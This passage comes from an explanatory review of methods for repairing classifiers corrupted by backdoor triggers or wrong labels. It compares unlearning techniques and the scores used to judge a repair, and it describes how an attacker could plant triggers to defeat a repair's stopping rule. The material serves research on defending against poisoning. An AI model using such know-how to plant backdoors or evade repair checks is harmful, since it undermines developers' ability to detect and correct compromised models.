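| Cognac | 79.3% | 82.3% | 75.5% | 56.6% |
| Trained on corrected data | 90.1% | 90.0% | 71.1% | 60.7% |

On CS, Cognac closed 76% of the gap in the affected classes but lost 7.5 points on the others. On Cora, it beat the model trained on corrected data in the affected classes but lost 4 points elsewhere. The repaired model may assign items to the affected classes too readily, which would raise its score on those classes and lower it on the others. Averaged over all identified fractions, the loss on the other classes was between 0.4 and 4.5 points.

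On a larger citation network with about 170,000 papers, Cognac beat retraining without the identified bad data by more than ten points on the affected classes, and was about eight times as efficient. Existing methods for graphs mostly failed even when they had the complete list of bad data. Kolipaka and colleagues attribute some of this failure to the way two of the methods, SCRUB and MEGU, keep the model's answers on the remaining data close to the original ones, which preserves errors when the original answers are wrong.

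Cognac depends on linked items usually belonging to the same class, as they did in most of the networks tested. Where links mostly join different classes, making an item more like its neighbors could do harm.

### Repair without a list of bad records

*SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) starts from records that are probably good instead of records known to be bad. It is designed for label errors, which are hard to tell apart from correctly labeled but unusual images. It selects the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss, since low loss suggests that a label is right.

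SAP runs these trusted images through the network and records the inputs to each layer. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which those inputs vary and the share of the variation, s_j, that each direction accounts for. SAP then gives each direction an importance between 0 and 1:

λ_j = a · s_j / ((a − 1) · s_j + 1)

When a is 10,000, a direction that accounts for 10% of the variation gets an importance of 0.999, and one that accounts for 0.001% gets 0.09. SAP changes the layer's weights to scale each direction by its importance. This suppresses patterns that the trusted images rarely produce. The network may be using those patterns to memorize wrong labels.

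The table shows averages over eight tests on each data set, with 10% or 25% of the labels wrong. The shares of the gap closed are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Images supplied | CIFAR-10 | Gap closed | CIFAR-100 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | None | 84.6% | – | 61.5% | – |
| SSD | 1,000 mislabeled, 5,000 to retain | 84.7% | 1% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 to retain | 86.2% | 21% | 62.2% | 9% |
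| SCRUB | 200 mislabeled, 1,000 to retain | 86.4% | 23% | 62.8% | 15% |
| SAP | 1,000, selected automatically | 87.7% | 40% | 63.2% | 19% |
| Retrained without the errors | – | 92.3% | 100% | 70.3% | 100% |

SSD, the best method Goel and colleagues tried against a trigger, was almost useless here. SCRUB did better with a fifth as many identified images. SAP had the highest average on both data sets, but most of the damage remained. Kodge and colleagues report that SAP raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 2.31 points on Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors.

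SAP may not work against triggers. A poisoned network fits patched images easily, so their loss could be low enough for SAP to select them as trusted.

CUTS, the method by Mozafari and colleagues, needs none of the original training data, but the developer has to know what kind of corruption to imitate. In the main tests, the researchers set aside 2% of the training images before training the model, or 1,000 images for CIFAR. They corrupted these in the same way as the training data, for example by adding the same patch and label. If further training on them changes the faulty model's weights from θ to θ′, the repaired weights are:

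θ_repaired = θ − k · (θ′ − θ)

CUTS averaged 90.3 on the poison unlearning score when removing a backdoor triggered by a white patch from a pretrained CLIP network. The clean reference model scored 94.5, and Potion scored 54.5. Fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labeled images scored zero because the backdoor still worked every time.

That score doesn't include corrected accuracy, but the researchers provide some indirect evidence that models classify patched pictures correctly. In a plot of one CIFAR-10 model's internal representations, patched pictures moved from their own cluster to the clusters of their true classes as k increased.

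When the corruption consisted of wrong labels, CUTS closed an average of 69.4% of the gap in pretrained CLIP networks, but only 27.5% in networks trained from random initial weights. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which seems to keep the weight changes that encode the corruption more separate from those that encode useful knowledge. If they overlap, subtracting the changes that encode the corruption also removes some useful knowledge.

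Fine-tuning on correctly labeled images did much better relative to CUTS on wrong labels than it did on the trigger. With 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, fine-tuning reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for CUTS. On Clothing1M, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points and CUTS by 2.8. Fine-tuning had an advantage because it used correct labels, which CUTS doesn't need. But a developer who can afford to have 1,000 images labeled carefully may do better with fine-tuning, which is also simple, provided the problem is wrong labels and not a trigger.

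### Choosing a method, and the evidence from language models

Results for SSD, Potion, REM and Cognac show that a developer can sometimes repair a model after finding a tenth or less of the bad data. No method was best for every kind of corruption. Potion is a good candidate when the corruption is a patch in the training images, but a poor one for scattered labeling errors. REM looks like the safest choice when the kind of corruption is unclear, although the evidence comes from its designers' own tests on three fairly simple kinds.

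Most of these tests used small image classifiers such as ResNet-9 and ResNet-18, and even the largest networks were far smaller than today's leading language models. Schoepf and colleagues expect REM to work in larger models, partly because other researchers have used a scheme like ETD to limit word-for-word memorization in language models. That makes REM worth trying in larger models, but preventing memorization during training is a different task from repairing a trained model.

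NPO is more directly connected to language models because it was developed for them. REM uses it partly because it succeeded in the *RESTOR* experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, although that success also depended on the kind of corruption. Schoepf and colleagues note that the *RESTOR* study didn't vary the fraction of corrupted data that had been identified, so it can't show how well NPO would work for a developer who had found only a tenth of the false passages.

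## Judging a repair when the clean answer is unknown

Most unlearning methods have settings that the user must choose. Goel and colleagues ran SSD with 50 combinations of settings in each test and reported the best one. Because they had planted the fault, they could have picked the combination with the highest corrected accuracy. A developer with a real fault can't do that, so Goel and colleagues used a substitute score that a developer could calculate.

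A developer would need the whole manipulated set to train the clean reference model, and true labels for affected inputs to measure corrected accuracy. For tissue scans, getting those labels means paying a pathologist. The developer may not have a clean validation set either, since validation data often comes from the same websites or annotators as the training data. The published scores for repair methods come from experiments in which the researchers had all of these.

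### A validation set with the same fault

The harm from a contaminated validation set depends on the corruption. Suppose a fraction η of its labels are random errors and there are K classes. A model whose true accuracy is a will then appear to have an accuracy of

a · (1 − η) + (1 − a) · η / (K − 1)

If 20% of the labels in a ten-class test set are wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate scores 76.1%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 72.2%. Both scores are well below the true accuracy, but the better model still scores higher.

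Swapped labels can make a validation set useless for judging a repair. If half the cats are labelled as dogs and half the dogs as cats, a model that classifies every animal correctly matches half the labels, and so does a model that gets every one wrong.

When the validation data includes mislabeled images with the backdoor trigger, a successful repair lowers measured accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 validation images have the trigger patch and the label "airplane", the backdoored model predicts "airplane" for all 100, while a repaired model does so only for the ten or so that really show airplanes. Measured accuracy then falls by about 0.9 points. Schoepf and Foster point out that a developer can't distinguish this drop from real damage to the model.

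Comparisons between methods can also depend on which methods were tuned on clean validation data. Mozafari and colleagues tuned SAP, one of the methods they compared with CUTS, by trying 14 values of its main setting on correctly labeled images. The CUTS algorithm selected its own setting without any correct labels.

### Counting changed predictions

Even a clean validation set is a poor guide on its own, because affected inputs may be so rare that the most accurate model on it still has the fault. Goel and colleagues therefore average two numbers with equal weight:

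Score = ½ · (validation accuracy) + ½ · (share of identified records whose predicted class changed)

This approach needs no true labels for the identified records, but it assumes that any change in the model's answer on those records is an improvement. The table applies it to invented models from the running example, using a clean validation set. Of the 400 identified images, 40 really show airplanes.

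| Model | Validation accuracy | Predictions changed | Score | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 90% | 0% | 45% | 10% |
| Properly repaired | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Never answers "airplane" | 81% | 100% | 90.5% | 81% |
| Calls every patched picture a frog | 90% | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The proper repair ranks third because it correctly leaves the 40 real airplanes alone. A developer using this score to choose between a ruined model and an untouched one would pick the ruined model.

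Schoepf and Foster criticize the rule for this reason and suspect that it explains some of the large accuracy losses that Goel and colleagues reported for SSD. The arithmetic partly supports this. Changing the last tenth of the predictions adds five points to the score, enough to offset a loss of up to ten points in validation accuracy, and SSD lost 8.9 points on average on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. But Schoepf and Foster also mention drops of up to 20 points. The rule would select a model with that much damage only if no milder setting removed the trigger, so the coarse grid of settings may have contributed.

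They also argue that contaminated validation data makes the rule stop too early. This effect is probably small in these experiments, which poisoned at most 2% of the images. A drop of 1.8 points in measured accuracy lowers the score by only 0.9 points, while removing the trigger raises it by about 45.

### Stopping when the bad labels collapse

Potion, by Schoepf and Foster, guides its search by how often the model still gives the identified images their bad labels, not by validation accuracy. It measures this rate each time it shrinks more weights. They observed that the rate stays high for a while and then drops suddenly. The search stops when the rate falls below a fraction ρ of its starting value, with ρ set at 20%.

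They chose 20% because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images really belong to the attacker's class, and a repaired model should keep giving those images that label. The other ten points are a safety margin. With ρ below about 10% on CIFAR-10, the search damaged the model to make it misclassify those images. With ρ at 50% or more, the search stopped before fully removing the trigger.

Between those limits, the exact value matters less but still has an effect. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for different search step sizes, with ρ kept at 20%. The "healed" scores again refer to new patched pictures.

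| Increase per step | Healed | Accuracy change | Healed, one image identified | Accuracy change, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | −1.3 | 50.1% | −0.9 |
| 10% | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |
| 100% | 95.6% | −1.8 | 80.6% | −1.9 |

The most careful search stopped closest to 20% and healed the least. Larger steps overshot 20% and removed more of the backdoor, so Schoepf and Foster conclude that 20% was too cautious. A developer couldn't have discovered this because they wouldn't have the "healed" column. The difference is largest with one identified image, probably because the rate can then only be 0% or 100%, so the search stops as soon as that one prediction changes.

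The rule assumes that a repair seriously damages the model only after it has removed the fault. That seems to hold for a trigger stored in a few weights, but not for scattered label errors. In tests by Schoepf and colleagues, Potion damaged models beyond recovery when it was used on such errors. A broken model no longer reproduces the bad labels, so it satisfies the rule.

REM uses a similar test to decide when to stop its removal step. Schoepf and colleagues recommend a threshold above chance and below the model's ordinary accuracy. The test is less risky in REM, which then retrains the damaged network.

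### Choosing the smallest edit that works

CUTS subtracts k times a weight change that imitates the corruption, and the developer has to choose k. For triggers, Mozafari and colleagues add the trigger to a set of stand-in images and try values of k from 0.05 to 4 in steps of 0.05. They take the smallest value at which ASR on the stand-ins is at most 1%.

The developer has to know what the trigger looks like and be able to reproduce it. The stand-ins should also exclude the attacker's class. If that class were airplanes and a tenth of the stand-ins showed them, an ASR of 1% would require the model to misclassify nearly all the airplanes.

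Choosing the smallest edit is meant to limit the damage, but it doesn't ensure that the damage is small. The results below are for ResNet-18 networks that Mozafari and colleagues trained from random initial weights.

| Data set | Share of images poisoned | Accuracy before CUTS | Accuracy after CUTS | ASR after CUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.3% | 69.2% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 89.9% | 62.2% | 1.1% |
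| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 89.2% | 73.1% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 69.7% | 58.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 67.5% | 52.8% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 66.6% | 60.1% | 1.3% |

The backdoor is almost gone in every case, but the first model's error rate on ordinary pictures has more than tripled. The same team made Potion stop at an ASR of 1% as well. That is much stricter than the 20% its designers used, and may partly explain why Potion badly damaged some of the team's models.

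A developer could catch these failures without labels. A backdoored model usually classifies unpatched pictures well, so its predictions can substitute for true labels. If accuracy falls from 90% to 69%, the old and new models' predictions must differ on at least 21% of ordinary pictures. The developer can also add the patch to those pictures and compare the new model's predictions with the old model's predictions on the unpatched versions. That would expose a model that classifies every patched picture as a frog. These comparisons wouldn't help when the bad data consists of wrong labels, because those labels also corrupt the old model's predictions on ordinary pictures.

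For wrong labels, CUTS uses a different rule. Label errors tend to blur the groups that a network forms from similar images. Mozafari and colleagues therefore find each stand-in image's nearest neighbors in the network's last internal layer and choose the k that maximizes

(average share of neighbors with the same predicted class) − max(0, r − V) / r

V is the number of classes that the model predicts for a reasonable number of images, and r is the number of classes it should use. Without this penalty, a model that classified every image as a frog would score a perfect 1. With ten classes, the penalty reduces its score to 0.1.

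A less drastic collapse could still score too well. If a model calls all cats dogs and its neighbors agree perfectly, it loses only 0.1 for the missing class and scores 0.9, which is higher than the score of a model that uses all ten classes with 88% agreement. For CIFAR-100 the researchers set r at 95, so five classes could disappear without any penalty. The score also doesn't depend on the names of the classes, so a model that swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout would score as well as a correct one.

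Most edits selected with the rule helped, but some made the model slightly worse. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, for example, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights fell from 61.0% to 60.2%. The rule had no option to leave the model unchanged, since the smallest k was 0.05.

The developer also has to guess the type of label error. For Clothing1M, Mozafari and colleagues assumed purely random errors, though they acknowledge the real pattern may be more complex. CUTS still raised accuracy, so a rough guess can be good enough.

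### When the identified records are a skewed sample

All the substitute scores depend to some extent on Goel and colleagues' assumption that the identified records are a random sample of the bad data, because the developer tests the repair on those records or on imitations of them.

Suppose the attacker used two triggers, the white patch on 250 images and faint waves on another 250. A tip-off leads the developer to 200 of the patched images and none of the others. After a repair that removes only the patch trigger, the model might classify 90% of patched pictures correctly but only 10% of pictures with the waves. Corrected accuracy over both groups would be 50%, but every test the developer ran would show success. A random audit that found 200 bad images would have turned up about 100 of each kind.

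Schoepf and Foster placed a patch in a random corner of each poisoned image, then gave each method one of those images, which showed the patch in only one corner. No method had any effect. When the patch always appeared in the same place, Potion healed 72% from one image on Imagenette.

If the sample is random, the developer can hold back part of it as a test. For example, they could set aside 100 identified images that don't show airplanes and repair the model with the rest. If the repaired model classifies none of those 100 as airplanes, they can be 95% confident that it misclassifies fewer than about 3% of all such bad images as airplanes. If the sample is skewed, this calculation applies only to the kind of record that the audit tends to find.

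Goel and colleagues note that the required size of a representative sample is an open question. The experiments suggest that it depends on the type of corruption, since one image was often enough when the corruption was a fixed patch.

### When some identified records are clean

Goel and colleagues' set-up has no false alarms, a complication they leave for later work. REM (2025) and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) use the same set-up, so their results don't show how well either method tolerates false alarms.

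Automatic detectors can flag many good images by mistake. Suppose one flags 2,800 images in the running example, including all 500 bad ones. Dividing the number of flagged images by the number of bad ones would give an identified fraction of 5.6, which is meaningless because a fraction of the bad images can't exceed 1.

Retraining still works well here, but the substitute scores don't. A perfect repair should change the model's answers on about 450 of the flagged images and leave the rest unchanged. The rule that counts changed predictions would score this repair at only 16%, and a method could raise its score by turning the model's correct answers on clean images into wrong ones.

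Potion's search would do even worse. After a perfect repair, the model would agree with about 84% of the flagged images' labels, because most of those labels are correct. To reach 20%, the search would have to make the model misclassify roughly 1,800 more images. With ten classes and a tenth of the poisoned images truly in the attacker's class, a perfect repair can meet the 20% limit only if at most about 11% of the flagged images are false alarms.

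So a developer should have people check a detector's output before using either rule. Checking 2,800 photographs takes a few hours, though it would be much harder to check medical scans or find a trigger that people can't see.

### When the affected domain is unclear

After a targeted attack such as Witches' Brew, the affected domain may be little more than the one picture that the model now misclassifies. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, fixing that error would raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If the developer doesn't know which picture the attacker chose, the model looks fine before and after the repair. A developer who assumed that the picture's whole class was affected would find that the model already classified that class well, and might conclude that the model needed no repair.

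Witches' Brew, one of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested, uses poisoned images with correct labels, so any rule based on changing the model's predictions for those images is unreliable. A clean reference model with 90% accuracy would classify about 90% of them correctly. A proper repair would therefore change only about 10% of the predictions and score (90 + 10) / 2 = 50% under Goel and colleagues' rule. A model that guessed at random would also score 50%, with 10% validation accuracy and 90% of predictions changed. Potion's search would continue until the model misclassified most of these correctly labeled images.

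Developers sometimes learn about a targeted attack from a user who reports a misclassified picture. They can then test the repaired model on that picture, but one picture is weak evidence, because almost any change to the model might flip a borderline prediction. Testing altered versions of the picture would help, as would checking that accuracy on similar pictures hasn't fallen.

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower accuracy on everything, so corrected accuracy is the same as overall accuracy. A researcher who set aside some ordinary pictures as "unaffected" would count the same improvement twice. Clean validation data works well for ranking repairs in this case, but it doesn't give the developer a target. If a repair raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, the developer doesn't know whether a clean model would have reached 82% or 95%.

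### When the attacker expects a repair

Goel and colleagues use two simple manipulations in their benchmark, neither of which was designed to resist unlearning. They say a good method should also withstand attackers who know how it works.

Research on deletion for privacy already considers users who attack the system. *Hard to Forget* (2021) noted that earlier work trusted users not to harm the system, and showed that they can contribute data chosen to be slow and computationally demanding to remove. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes this attack and camouflaged poisoning, which makes a model misbehave only after a deletion.

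An attacker can exploit the substitute scores in other ways. One who expected Potion could put the patch on 300 real airplanes, which already belong to the target class, as well as 200 other pictures. After a perfect repair, the model would still call about 60% of the identified images airplanes, so the search would continue past that point and damage the model. Schoepf and Foster argue that the stopping value ρ should be easy to set in practice because a real attacker would gain nothing by putting the trigger on images from the target class, but this assumes that the attacker ignores the possibility of repair.

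The developer could defeat this trick by looking at the identified images and leaving out the ones with correct labels. This would also fix the false alarms above, and with a true label for every identified image, the developer could measure accuracy instead of counting changes. Doing this for 400 ordinary photographs seems well worth the effort. But an attacker who knew the developer's method would probably look for other weaknesses, and tests on fixed triggers can't show how well a method would work against such an attacker.

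### Guarantees for repair

Goel and colleagues asked in 2024 whether anyone could design methods that guarantee corrected accuracy and retain accuracy, rather than indistinguishability from a retrained model. Two newer papers offer formal guarantees, but still use the retrained model as the standard. One of them, *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025), is for developers who no longer have the training data, a situation similar to the one CUTS addresses. It guarantees that the result will be statistically hard to tell apart from a model retrained without the deleted records.

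*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) deals with long series of deletions. It proves that, with enough data and with high probability, one correction step per deletion keeps the parameters within a distance τ of those of a model refitted without the deleted records. Its noise level is

σ = 2τ · √(2 ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about six times τ.

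These guarantees apply to repair only if the developer has found all the bad data. If the 100 missed images are enough to keep the backdoor working in retrained models, it will work in the certified models too.

RELOAD, the method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, has no theoretical guarantee, which the paper leaves to future work. The evidence that it can repair a model comes from tests with planted faults. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, its corrected accuracy was high at every tested fraction of poisoned images identified. Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD in the CIFAR-100 poisoning tests but took much more computation.

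A developer who can produce affected inputs and label them correctly can get a more modest guarantee by testing the repaired model. If the test uses 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, the measured corrected accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The margin grows to 6.2 points if the developer uses the same pictures to choose among 50 settings. The test works for any repair method and doesn't require a clean reference model. The guarantee covers only the kind of input tested, so it doesn't rule out a second trigger that nobody has found.
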